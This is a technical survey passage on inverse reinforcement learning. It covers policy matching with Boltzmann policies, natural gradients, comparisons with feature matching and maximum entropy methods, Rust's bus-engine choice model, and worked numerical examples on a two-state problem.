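Here $\theta$ is a list of reward parameters, such as the weights of known features. Every policy the learner can choose comes from planning with some reward, so fitting the expert's actions in the recorded states also determines what the learner does in other states. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still formulates IRL in this two-level form, with an outer loss on the policy and an inner planning problem.

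### From a reward to a loss

For a given $\theta$, a planner first solves for the optimal action values $Q^*_\theta$. An exactly optimal policy would be no use to a gradient method, because it stays constant as $\theta$ changes and then jumps when another action becomes best. Neu and Szepesvári therefore use a Boltzmann policy, which favours better actions without always taking the best:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q^*_\theta(s,a)/\eta\big)}{\sum_b\exp\big(Q^*_\theta(s,b)/\eta\big)} .$$

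The temperature $\eta$ sets how noisy the choices are. Only differences between action values matter, so replacing the values with advantages gives the same policy. The noise affects only the current choice, since $Q^*_\theta$ assumes optimal behaviour from the next step on.

The loss compares these probabilities with the expert's:

$$J(\theta)=\frac12\sum_s d_E(s)\sum_a\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\pi_E(a\mid s)\big)^2 .$$

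The weight $d_E(s)$ is the share of recorded steps that the expert spent in state $s$, and $\pi_E$ is estimated by counting actions. The 2007 paper omits the factor ½, which doubles the loss without moving its minimum.

In the two-state example, take an expert who always acts optimally and visits A and B equally often, and set the temperature to 0.5. Under the true reward, the margin in A is 0.5, so the learner moves with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.731$. The margin in B is 1.5, so it stays with probability $1/(1+e^{-3})=0.953$. The loss is

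$$\tfrac12\big(0.269^2+0.047^2\big)\approx0.037 .$$

The same calculation gives the loss for other rewards:

| Reward | Margins in A and B | Probability of the expert's action in A and B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.250 |
| True reward | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.731 and 0.953 | 0.037 |
| True reward, doubled | 1 and 3 | 0.881 and 0.998 | 0.007 |
| False reward (also 1 for moving out of A) | 1 and 1 | 0.881 and 0.881 | 0.014 |

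The zero reward now fits badly, which is an improvement. But the false reward, which failed when someone rewired the controls, has less than half the loss of the true one. Doubling the true reward reverses that order, and doubling it again lowers the loss further. No finite reward minimises the loss, because the expert never makes a mistake and a Boltzmann policy always gives wrong actions some probability. Neu and Szepesvári remark in a footnote that strictly stochastic policies force a unique solution when the expert is deterministic, but in this example that is true only if something else bounds the reward. Fixing the temperature doesn't help, because action values grow in proportion to the reward, so doubling the reward has exactly the same effect on the policy as halving the temperature.

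### The derivative of an action value

To lower the loss, the learner needs to know how each action probability responds to each reward parameter. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_k}=\sum_s d_E(s)\sum_a\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\pi_E(a\mid s)\big)\frac{\partial\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta_k},$$

$$\frac{\partial\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta_k}=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\eta}\Big[\frac{\partial Q^*_\theta(s,a)}{\partial\theta_k}-\sum_b\pi_\theta(b\mid s)\frac{\partial Q^*_\theta(s,b)}{\partial\theta_k}\Big].$$

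An action becomes more probable if the parameter raises its value by more than the average over the actions in that state. What remains is the derivative of $Q^*_\theta$, and Neu and Szepesvári show that it solves an equation of its own:

$$\frac{\partial Q^*_\theta(s,a)}{\partial\theta_k}=\frac{\partial r_\theta(s,a)}{\partial\theta_k}+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_b\pi^*(b\mid s')\frac{\partial Q^*_\theta(s',b)}{\partial\theta_k}.$$

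This is Bellman's equation for the fixed policy $\pi^*$, which is optimal for the current reward, with the reward replaced by its derivative. Code that evaluates policies can therefore compute the derivatives, one parameter at a time. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the solution for the $k$th weight is the expected discounted total of feature $k$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on.

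The equation has no term for changes in the optimal policy because a small enough change in $\theta$ leaves the best actions unchanged, unless two actions are tied. At a tie, the derivative may not exist. For example, let $\theta$ be the reward for staying in B, with every other reward zero. If $\theta$ is positive, moving from A to B is worth $\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative, the agent can move to B and leave again without receiving that reward, so moving is worth 0. The action value is therefore $\max(\theta,0)$, which has no derivative at $\theta = 0$.

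Such kinks are rare because there is a limit to how fast action values change with $\theta$. If a unit change in $\theta$ changes any reward by at most $R$, it changes any action value by at most $R+\gamma R+\gamma^2R+\dots=R/(1-\gamma)$. In the example this limit is 2, and the value of staying in B changes at that rate when $\theta$ is positive, because it equals $2\theta$. By Rademacher's theorem, a function whose rate of change is limited in this way is differentiable except on a set of measure zero, and a randomly drawn $\theta$ has zero probability of landing in that set.

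A deliberately chosen $\theta$ may hit it, though, and the all-zero reward, an obvious starting point, makes all actions tie in every state. Li, Sui and Burdick (2017) raised the missing derivatives as an objection in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smooth approximation, which makes the action values differentiable everywhere but slightly wrong. A parameter controls how closely the approximation follows the true maximum.

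### Redundant parameters and natural gradients

Many changes to the reward parameters have no effect on the policy. In the two-state example, the reward table has four entries, but the policy has only two free numbers, the probability of moving in A and the probability of staying in B. Near the true reward, the table can change in two independent directions without affecting either probability, and both are cases of potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, for Boltzmann policies and rewards that depend only on the state and the action, every reward change that preserves the policy is potential shaping.

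A plain gradient step also depends on the choice of parameterization. If a distance feature switches from metres to centimetres, the gradient for its weight grows by a factor of 100, and any given change in that weight has 100 times the effect on the reward. With the same step size, one gradient step therefore moves the reward 10,000 times as far along that feature.

The natural gradient measures the length of a step by how much it changes the policy. Let $H$ be the matrix of derivatives of all the action probabilities with respect to all the parameters. The step is

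$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta-\alpha\,(H^\top H)^{\dagger}\,\nabla J(\theta).$$

The dagger marks the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse because it exists even when some parameter directions have no effect on the policy. The update doesn't move along those directions. With very small steps, the sequence of policies is then the same for any equivalent choice of parameters.

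Natural gradients also help where the loss is nearly flat. If $\theta$ is again the reward for staying in B, the slope of the loss at $\theta=1$ is about −0.059, so a plain step with $\alpha=1$ goes to 1.06 and reduces the loss from 0.037 to 0.034. The natural gradient divides the slope by $H^\top H$, which is about 0.114, so the step goes to 1.52 and reduces the loss to 0.016. With several parameters, the two steps usually differ in direction as well as length.

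### Grid worlds and sailing

Neu and Szepesvári tested the method on grids of 10 by 10 cells, where each move succeeded 70% of the time. They built the reward from five essentially random features with random weights between −1 and 1, and recorded ten runs of 100 steps by an optimal expert. They tried plain gradients, natural gradients and RPROP, a standard method that adapts its step sizes. They compared the results with the max-margin version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, for which they reported the best policy from the first 100 rounds. This choice favours the max-margin method.

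The scores are the squared policy error, without the factor ½, of the optimal policy for the learned reward. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Method | Original features | Transformed features | Perturbed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| Natural gradient | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |
| RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |
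| Max margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |

The transformed features were the originals mixed by a random invertible matrix, so a weighted sum could still express the true reward. The perturbed features included random noise of up to half a feature's largest value, which made this impossible in general. Plain gradients did best only on the original features, while natural gradients and RPROP performed well in all three conditions. An exactly invariant method should score the same on original and transformed features, so the natural gradient's drop from 0.0051 to 0 probably reflects different runs or finite step sizes. When Neu and Szepesvári varied the amount of data, plain gradients did best with few samples and natural gradients with many, but the differences were small.

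The second test was a sailing problem, in which a boat must cross a lake in the shortest time while the wind shifts at random. At each waypoint the sailor picks one of eight directions, and the reward depends on the angle to the wind. The true reward weights ranged from −1 for sailing with the wind to −100,000 for sailing straight into it. On a 4-by-4 grid of waypoints, averaged over five runs, the policies learned with natural gradients chose the wrong action in clearly fewer states than those learned with the max-margin method.

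Both tests measure policy error, which policy matching, unlike feature matching, is designed to minimise. Neu and Szepesvári knew the true weights in both problems but didn't report how close the learned weights came. In the sailing problem, the largest weight is unlikely to have been learned accurately, because a penalty of 50,000 for sailing into the wind would presumably produce the same behaviour as one of 100,000.

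Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later measured both the distance between the learned and true weights and the value lost by planning with the learned ones. These are their results on a grid of 24 by 24 cells with 36 weights, from ten runs of 50 steps:

| Method | Distance from true weights | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Policy matching, plain gradient | 3.77 | 0.15 |
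| Policy matching, natural gradient | 3.04 | 2.49 |
| Policy matching plus a prior on the weights | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Maximum-margin planning | 0.85 | 10.74 |

Choi and Kim drew each of the 36 true weights from a normal distribution with variance 0.1, so a guess of zero for all of them would be about $\sqrt{3.6}\approx1.9$ from the truth. Plain policy matching learned weights twice that far from the truth, yet they produced nearly optimal plans. Some of this distance may be harmless, since tripling the true weights would move them by about 3.8 without changing the optimal policy. Adding a prior, here the same distribution that had generated the true weights, cut the distance by a factor of almost eight but barely changed the value lost. Maximum-margin planning learned weights close to the true ones but produced by far the worst plans in the table.

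The natural gradient lost much more value than the plain gradient on this grid and the other five. Choi and Kim suggest that its way of measuring steps works poorly when there are many reward parameters. Neu and Szepesvári used only five reward parameters in their grid tests, so their ranking of the two gradients may not extend to larger problems.

### Why feature matching depends on units

The max-margin method has trouble with transformed features because feature matching stops when the learner's discounted feature totals are within some distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, and that distance depends on the features' units. Neu and Szepesvári identify this dependence as their original motivation.

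Suppose there are two features. The expert's totals are $(0,1)$, the learner's are $(-0.01,1)$, and the true reward weights both features equally. The learner then earns 99% of the expert's return. Now suppose that the first feature matters 1,000 times as much in the true reward, although the algorithm still measures it in the old units. The expert's return is the same as before, but the learner's falls to $1-1000\times0.01=-9$ times the expert's. In general, if the true reward scales the features by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and the expert's second total is $\mu_{E,2}$, the ratio of the learner's return to the expert's is

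$$1-\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{E,2}},$$

which has no lower limit.

This is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. Their bound multiplies $\epsilon$ by the length of the true weight vector, which they assume is at most 1, and in this example the length has grown to about 700. But making that assumption requires knowing roughly how the features should be scaled, which a user who has to learn the reward may not know. Only matching the totals exactly is safe under every scaling.

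Policy matching compares probabilities, which have no units. Rescaling a feature changes the weights needed to produce a given policy, but the same policies can still be produced. It can also change the path of a plain gradient search, as the results with transformed features show. Natural gradients are meant to remove that dependence.

### Five algorithms and a treebank

In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Szepesvári put policy matching into a common framework with four other algorithms. Each one minimises some measure of dissimilarity between a reward and the expert's record, and each updates the weights by

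$$\theta_{k+1}=g\big(g^{-1}(\theta_k)+\alpha_k\Delta_k\big).$$

The updates add to the weights if $g$ leaves its input unchanged, and multiply the weights if $g$ is the exponential function. The algorithms differ mainly in what they compare. Abbeel and Ng's projection method compares feature totals, while Syed and Schapire's game method and maximum-margin planning compare returns. Policy matching compares action probabilities in each state, and maximum entropy IRL compares the probabilities of whole paths.

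The application was parsing, which means finding the grammatical structure of a sentence. A parser can build a tree from the top down by repeatedly applying grammar rules, such as one that splits a verb phrase into a verb and a noun phrase. In the decision process, a state is a partly built tree, an action applies one rule, and the reward is that rule's score. The best tree is the one whose rules have the highest total reward. The experts are the linguists who annotated the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* sentences with hand-made parse trees. The unknown reward consists of 3,392 rule scores.

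Neu and Szepesvári trained on sentences of up to 15 words and first tested on the section researchers usually hold out. They then repeated the comparison with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. They scored parsers by F1, which combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. The baseline estimated each rule's score from how often the rule occurs. All learned parsers below used regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The perceptron in the table is maximum-margin planning without its loss term.

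| Method | F1, held-out section | Error cut against baseline | F1, cross-validation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.47 | – | 86.12 (0.80) |
| Perceptron | 86.73 | 14.55% | 87.25 (0.75) |
| Game method | 87.02 | 16.42% | 86.09 (0.95) |
| Maximum entropy | 87.69 | 20.73% | 88.16 (0.67) |
| Maximum margin | 88.11 | 23.44% | 87.91 (0.87) |
| Policy matching | 88.58 | 26.46% | 88.46 (0.64) |

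On the held-out section, policy matching had a clear lead over maximum entropy. Under cross-validation the lead shrank to 0.3 points, less than half the standard deviation of either method. Neu and Szepesvári found no significant difference among policy matching, maximum margin and maximum entropy. Without regularisation the order changed again, with maximum margin at 88.45, maximum entropy at 88.28 and policy matching at 88.26. All three were significantly better than the perceptron and the game method. The projection method did worse than the baseline in the held-out tests. Neu and Szepesvári concluded that testing on a single section, as is customary in their field, can be misleading.

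Policy matching benefited most from regularisation. In cross-validation, the share of sentences it parsed perfectly rose from 48.9% to 52.8%, and the standard deviation fell from 5.4 to 2.0. One reason may be that the reward can keep growing, as in the two-state example. The treebank gives one right tree per sentence, so larger scores can keep improving the fit unless a penalty on the weights limits them. The test cannot show whether the method recovers the true reward, because nobody knows a true score for a grammar rule.

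### Local minima and repeated planning

The policy-matching loss is generally not convex, so a gradient search can stop at a poor solution. However, Neu and Szepesvári note that if the expert is deterministic and the record covers every state, the problem has an equivalent convex quadratic programme with linear constraints.

The Boltzmann loss still has flat regions, even in the two-state example. If the search starts at $\theta=-5$, staying in B gives a reward of −5 per step, so the learner almost never stays there. The loss is 0.625, but the slope is only about −0.0001 because the probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the reward. A plain gradient step therefore barely changes $\theta$, while a natural-gradient step with $\alpha=1$ raises it by about 5,500. The large step happens to produce the right behaviour here, but steps of that size may partly explain why natural gradients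 did badly in Choi and Kim's tests.

In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) replaced the squared error with a logarithmic loss by maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions. This loss stays steep when the learner is confidently wrong. On a 16-by-16 grid with 30 or more recorded runs, their method earned more reward than six others, including policy matching. They also replaced the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smooth average, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

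The computation needed to plan again after every change to $\theta$ is a more practical obstacle. Choi and Kim avoided some of it by checking whether an earlier optimal policy was still optimal under the new reward and, if so, reusing its derivatives. This made their gradient method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

Neu and Szepesvári suggested running the planner and the reward updates in parallel at different speeds. Since a small change in the reward changes the action values only slightly, the planner could start from its last answer and stay close to the correct one. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) develops a method of this kind for a likelihood objective, alternating one policy improvement with one reward update. The method provably converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but this may not be the best solution. *Understanding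 Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) compares the computation needed by nested and single-loop versions of its method. The nested version plans for longer in each successive round, so $K$ rounds take on the order of $K^2$ planning updates, while the single-loop version makes one update per round. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) still describes alternating between reward and policy as the usual practice, and proposes training each component once, in sequence.

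### Label bias

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected to the choice model itself. Suppose there are three equally good routes to a destination. At the first junction, one road leads straight there, and the other leads to a second junction, where it splits in two. A Boltzmann policy on optimal action values gives both roads equal probability at each junction, so it takes the direct route 50% of the time and each of the others 25%. A model that assigns probabilities to whole paths gives each route a third. The Boltzmann policy's uneven split is an example of label bias, a term from the literature on labelling sequences. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) attributes this bias to the number of junctions on a path, since each one divides the probability again.

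Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with 7,403 trips held out for testing. The most likely route shared 77.3% of its distance with the driver's actual route under the action-level model and 78.8% under the path-level model, a small but statistically significant difference. The path-level model was much better at assigning probabilities, making the average recorded route nearly three times as likely. The experiment tested the choice model that policy matching shares with other methods, but did not test the squared loss.

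Neu and Szepesvári replied that many applications don't require the learner to reproduce the expert's distribution over paths. A parser needs one good tree, and a navigation system needs one good route. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) likewise treats the choice between matching the optimal policy and matching the path distribution as dependent on the task. Neu and Szepesvári added that methods comparing returns may have the same problem, because a learned reward with several optimal policies doesn't determine which paths the learner takes. Their parser could build the same tree by applying the same rules in different orders. They removed that ambiguity by always expanding the leftmost unfinished phrase, which leaves the optimal values unchanged.

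The reply is convincing when only the behaviour matters, but less so when someone wants the reward. Suppose drivers take each of the three routes a third of the time, so at the first junction they choose the road that splits twice as often as the direct one. With a temperature of 0.5, policy matching can reproduce this only by making the road that splits worth $0.5\ln2\approx0.35$ more, although all three routes are equally good. If drivers instead decide at each junction and split 50–25–25, the path-level model errs the other way and has to make the direct route worth 0.35 more than the others. Which model distorts the reward depends on how the drivers choose. With equal thirds, soft values would remove the distortion, because the soft value of a junction with two equally good exits is $0.5\ln2$ higher than the value of either exit.

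## A model of noisy choice turns the gap into a likelihood (1987 to 2010)

Neu and Szepesvári made the policy noisy so that a gradient method could work. Economists had already built noise into the decision problem, because a deterministic policy gives probability zero to any record that departs from it. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace the engine in each bus.

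If running costs rise with mileage and nothing else matters, the optimal policy is to replace the engine once its mileage passes a threshold. Zurcher replaced engines at between 82,400 and 387,300 miles, so no single threshold fits his decisions. A common fix is to add an error term to the predicted action. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because it assumes that Zurcher plans optimally and then departs from the plan at random.

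Rust assumed instead that Zurcher knew things missing from the records. Each action $a$ has reward $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where Zurcher sees the shock $\varepsilon(a)$ but the economist doesn't. A failed component might lower the reward for keeping the engine, and a full workshop might lower the reward for replacing it. Zurcher always takes the best action, but his choices look random to someone who sees only the mileage.

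### From random payoffs to soft values

Two assumptions make this model tractable. First, the shocks are new each month and depend on the past only through the observed state, so once we know the mileage, knowing about a hidden fault in March doesn't help predict hidden faults in April. Rust admits this is a strong assumption. Second, the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, whose scale $\eta$ is the temperature.

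Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of an action apart from its current shock. Leaving out a constant shift that gives the shocks a mean of zero, the probability that action $a$ is worth at most $x$ in total is $\exp(-e^{-(x-Q(s,a))/\eta})$. The shocks are independent across actions, so the probability that the best action is worth at most $x$ is the product

$$\prod_a \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-Q(s,a))/\eta}\big)=\exp\!\Big(-e^{-x/\eta}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}\Big).$$

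This is another Gumbel distribution, and its mean is the soft value of the state:

$$V_\eta(s)=\eta\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q_\eta(s,a)/\eta\big).$$

The soft Bellman equation carries that value back one step,

$$Q_\eta(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\eta(s'),$$

and a standard integral gives the probability that action $a$ comes out best:

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(Q_\eta(s,a)/\eta)}{\sum_b\exp(Q_\eta(s,b)/\eta)}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_\eta(s,a)-V_\eta(s)}{\eta}\Big).$$

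Policy matching used the same softmax formula, but its action values assumed perfect behaviour from the next step on. Here the action values account for the shocks that will affect later choices too. Soft value iteration still shrinks the error by the factor $\gamma$ in every sweep, as ordinary value iteration does.

In the two-state example at temperature 1, the equations are

$$V(A)=\log\big(e^{0.5V(B)}+e^{0.5V(A)}\big),\qquad V(B)=\log\big(e^{1+0.5V(B)}+e^{0.5V(A)}\big),$$

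and their solution is $V(A)=1.765$ and $V(B)=2.462$. The expert moves in A with probability 0.586 and stays in B with probability 0.794. A Boltzmann policy on the hard values would give 0.622 and 0.818. The soft probabilities are closer to a half because B's lead over A has shrunk from 1 to about 0.7. The choice in A is closer, so being able to pick the action with the luckier shock is worth more there.

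### The same model from entropy

Ziebart and colleagues started from feature matching. Many policies can match the expert's feature totals, and the principle of maximum entropy picks the one that commits to the least beyond that match. Their 2008 version maximised the entropy of the distribution over whole paths. In 2010 Ziebart replaced this with causal entropy, which adds up the randomness of each action given what the agent knows when it acts. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

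$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mu_E,$$

where $H(q)=-\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)$ is the entropy of a choice.

The constraint needs one Lagrange multiplier per feature, and these multipliers act as reward weights $\theta$. For fixed weights, the policy maximises expected reward plus entropy. In a single state, with a weight $\eta$ on entropy, the problem is to choose probabilities $q$ that maximise

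$$\sum_a q(a)\,Q(s,a)+\eta H(q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, gives Rust's choice probabilities, $q(a)\propto\exp(Q(s,a)/\eta)$. Substituting these into the objective gives Rust's soft value, $\eta\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\eta)$.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the equivalence in full. With independent, mean-zero Gumbel shocks of scale 1 and an entropy weight of 1, a given reward and discount factor produce the same action values, policy and distribution over recorded runs in both models. The result extends to other temperatures by rescaling the reward. A record of states and actions therefore cannot show which model is correct.

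The models still differ in what the soft value means. In the example, the noisy agent starting in A collects an expected discounted reward of 0.519, and the remaining 1.246 of the soft value comes from entropy. In Rust's model, that 1.246 is a real benefit, the gain from seeing the shocks before choosing. In the entropy model, it is a bonus for acting unpredictably, and Rawat and Rust doubt that people have any reason to want such a bonus. Economists have to choose between these interpretations to measure welfare, but engineers can ignore the difference if they only need a policy.

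The change from path entropy to causal entropy matters when the environment is random. Suppose one route always returns 9, and a shortcut has an even chance of returning 10 or −100. If we extend the path model by multiplying each path's weight by its transition probabilities, the shortcut gets a weight of $0.5e^{10}\approx11{,}013$ for the good outcome and almost nothing for the bad one, while the sure route gets $e^9\approx8{,}103$. The model then gives the shortcut a 58% probability, because it treats the outcome as if the agent could choose it. The causal model uses the shortcut's expected return of −45 and gives it a probability near zero. In deterministic environments, including most road maps, the two models agree.

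### The log-probability of an action is its soft advantage

Taking the logarithm of the softmax rule and changing the sign gives

$$-\log\pi_\eta(a_E\mid s)=\frac{V_\eta(s)-Q_\eta(s,a_E)}{\eta}.$$

The numerator is the advantage gap with soft values in place of hard ones. Maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions therefore minimises the sum of these soft gaps. The soft gap never reaches zero, because even the best action has a probability below 1.

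Soft gaps also add up to a return gap, by the same cancellation as hard ones. Multiply each by $\gamma^t$, substitute the soft Bellman equation and sum along the expert's path:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t\big[V_\eta(s_t)-Q_\eta(s_t,a_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V_\eta(s_0)\big]-\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t).$$

The right side is the soft return gap, the best achievable total of reward and entropy minus the reward the expert earned. For an expert who starts in A, moves to B and stays, this gap is $1.765-1=0.765$. On the left side, the first choice has a soft gap of 0.534. Each later choice has a gap of 0.231, and their discounted weights sum to 1, so together they add 0.231. The left side is therefore $0.534+0.231=0.765$, equal to the right.

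Gleave and Toyer derive this identity for a finite horizon under two conditions. First, each step needs its discount weight, as with the hard gaps, and an ordinary likelihood leaves this weight out. Second, the terms cancel only if the recorded next states follow the transition probabilities. In a short record from a random environment, they do so only approximately.

The soft gaps approach the hard ones as the temperature falls. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, a soft maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most $\eta\log|\mathcal{A}|$, and adding this up over all future steps gives

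$$V^*(s)\ \le\ V_\eta(s)\ \le\ V^*(s)+\frac{\eta\log|\mathcal{A}|}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the example the excess is at most $1.386\,\eta$.

| Temperature | Soft value of A | Soft value of B | Soft gap, moving in A | Soft gap, staying in A | Soft gap, leaving B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.765 | 2.462 | 0.534 | 0.882 | 1.579 |
| 0.5 | 1.206 | 2.056 | 0.178 | 0.603 | 1.453 |
| 0.1 | 1.001 | 2.000 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 1.500 |
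| Hard values | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The degeneracy returns in this limit because, under the zero reward, every choice has a soft gap of $\eta\log 2$, which goes to zero with the temperature. At a fixed positive temperature, the zero reward gives a loss of $\log2\approx0.693$ per choice, and an informative reward can give a lower one.

How much better depends on the expert. The next table gives the average log loss for two experts at temperature 1, with A and B weighted equally. One expert never errs, and the other acts on the true reward with noise, moving in A 58.6% of the time and staying in B 79.4% of the time.

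| Reward | Expert who never errs | Noisy expert |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| True reward | 0.382 | 0.594 |
| True reward, doubled | 0.206 | 0.676 |
| False reward (also 1 for moving out of A) | 0.313 | 0.623 |

With the perfect expert, the likelihood has the same faults as the squared policy loss: it is higher for the false reward than for the true one, and it always rises as the reward is scaled up. With the noisy expert, the true reward has a higher likelihood than the false one. The expert's error rates differ between A and B, and they show how much value each error loses relative to the temperature, provided that the expert makes errors in the way the model assumes. Other rewards can still fit the noisy expert equally well.

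The identity also makes the optimisation easier. For a reward with weights $\theta$ on known features, the soft value is the maximum, over all policies, of an expression that is linear in $\theta$, so it is convex. The expert's return is linear in $\theta$, so the soft return gap is convex as well and has no false minima. Its gradient is

$$\mu(\pi_\theta)-\mu_E,$$

the model's feature totals minus the expert's. If $\theta$ is the reward for staying in B, the gradient at $\theta=1$ for the perfect expert is $0.519-1=-0.481$, so a gradient step raises $\theta$. At $\theta=-5$, where the squared policy loss was almost flat, the slope is close to −1. Any finite minimum is a point where the feature totals match, so with this choice model maximum likelihood also achieves Abbeel and Ng's goal.

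Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 Bayesian method lies between policy matching and this model. It combines a prior over rewards with a softmax likelihood and samples from the resulting posterior, so it outputs a range of plausible rewards. It uses hard action values, as policy matching does. With these values, the log loss is still a smoothed gap, but its terms no longer cancel along a path, and the convexity argument fails. Rawat and Rust note that Ramachandran and Amir connected their method to the earlier ones by showing that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin algorithm finds the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours sparse rewards.

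### What separates this from behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning minimises the same loss, $-\log\pi(a_E\mid s)$, averaged over the same recorded pairs. Kang shows that this average differs from cloning's Kullback–Leibler objective only by the expert's entropy, which the learner cannot change. The methods differ because cloning can pick any action probabilities in each state, while the reward learner can pick only policies that are soft-optimal for some permitted reward.

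The restriction has no effect if every reward is permitted. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward $\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ always fits perfectly at temperature 1. The soft value of every state is then $\log\sum_a\pi_E(a\mid s)=\log1=0$, so the action values equal the rewards and the softmax rule returns $\pi_E$. Learning this reward is therefore equivalent to cloning the expert's policy.

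Suppose instead that only staying in B can carry a reward, of unknown size $\theta$. The record contains only choices made in B, and 79.4% of them are to stay. A clone learns the probability 0.794 for staying in B and nothing about A. The reward learner finds that only $\theta=1$ produces 79.4%, and it predicts that the expert would move in A with probability 0.586. This prediction comes from the restriction on rewards and the known dynamics, not from the loss. If the restriction is wrong, for example because the expert also likes leaving A, the prediction for A will be wrong too, and the error can't be detected from the record.

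### Four losses for one choice

With two actions, the log loss depends only on the margin $m$ and equals $\log(1+e^{-m/\eta})$. The perceptron loss, $\max(0,-m)$, is the advantage gap. The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, is zero only when the margin is at least 1, which is also the margin that maximum-margin planning requires when a wrong choice has a loss of 1. The squared policy error, $(1-\pi(a_E\mid s))^2$, is Neu and Szepesvári's loss for a single observed choice. Under the true reward with hard values, the margin is 1.5 for staying in B, 0.5 for moving in A and −0.5 for staying in A. The last column adds a mistake with a much more negative margin.

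| Loss, at temperature 1 | Margin 1.5 | Margin 0.5 | Margin −0.5 | Margin −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Log loss | 0.201 | 0.474 | 0.974 | 5.007 |
| Squared policy error | 0.033 | 0.143 | 0.387 | 0.987 |

The perceptron, hinge and log losses keep growing roughly linearly with the size of a mistake. Lowering the margin from −5 to −10 adds about 5 to each of them but only 0.013 to the squared policy error, which can't exceed 1. If an expert takes an action that no sensible reward explains, fitting with the log loss will distort the reward to make that action more probable, while the action will have little effect on a reward fitted with the squared error.

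Suppose the expert faces one choice repeatedly and picks the better action nine times in ten. The average perceptron loss is smallest at a margin of zero, which brings back the all-zero reward. The average hinge loss is smallest at a margin of 1 for any error rate above zero and below a half. Only with the log loss and the squared error does the best margin reflect how often the expert errs. For both, it is $\ln9\approx2.2$, the margin at which a softmax chooser errs one time in ten.

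### Fitting the model

Rust's estimator, the nested fixed-point algorithm, has two loops. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for the current reward parameters, and the outer loop changes the parameters to raise the likelihood. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that the algorithm follows the same gradient as Ziebart's method when rewards are linear in features. Rust divided mileage into 90 bands of 5,000 miles and used 8,156 monthly observations from 104 buses. Each evaluation of the likelihood and its derivatives took an IBM PC about four minutes, one of which was spent on the inner loop.

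The fitted reward depends heavily on the discount factor, which Rust fixed in advance. With a monthly factor of 0.9999, a new engine costs 9.76 units, and each additional 5,000 miles adds 0.0026 units to monthly running costs. The average replacement cost \$8,062 in the company's records, so a unit is worth about \$826 and the added running cost is about \$2 a month. With a discount factor of zero, the same calculation gives about \$78 a month. These running-cost estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, but the two models' log-likelihoods are close, at −6,055 and −6,062.

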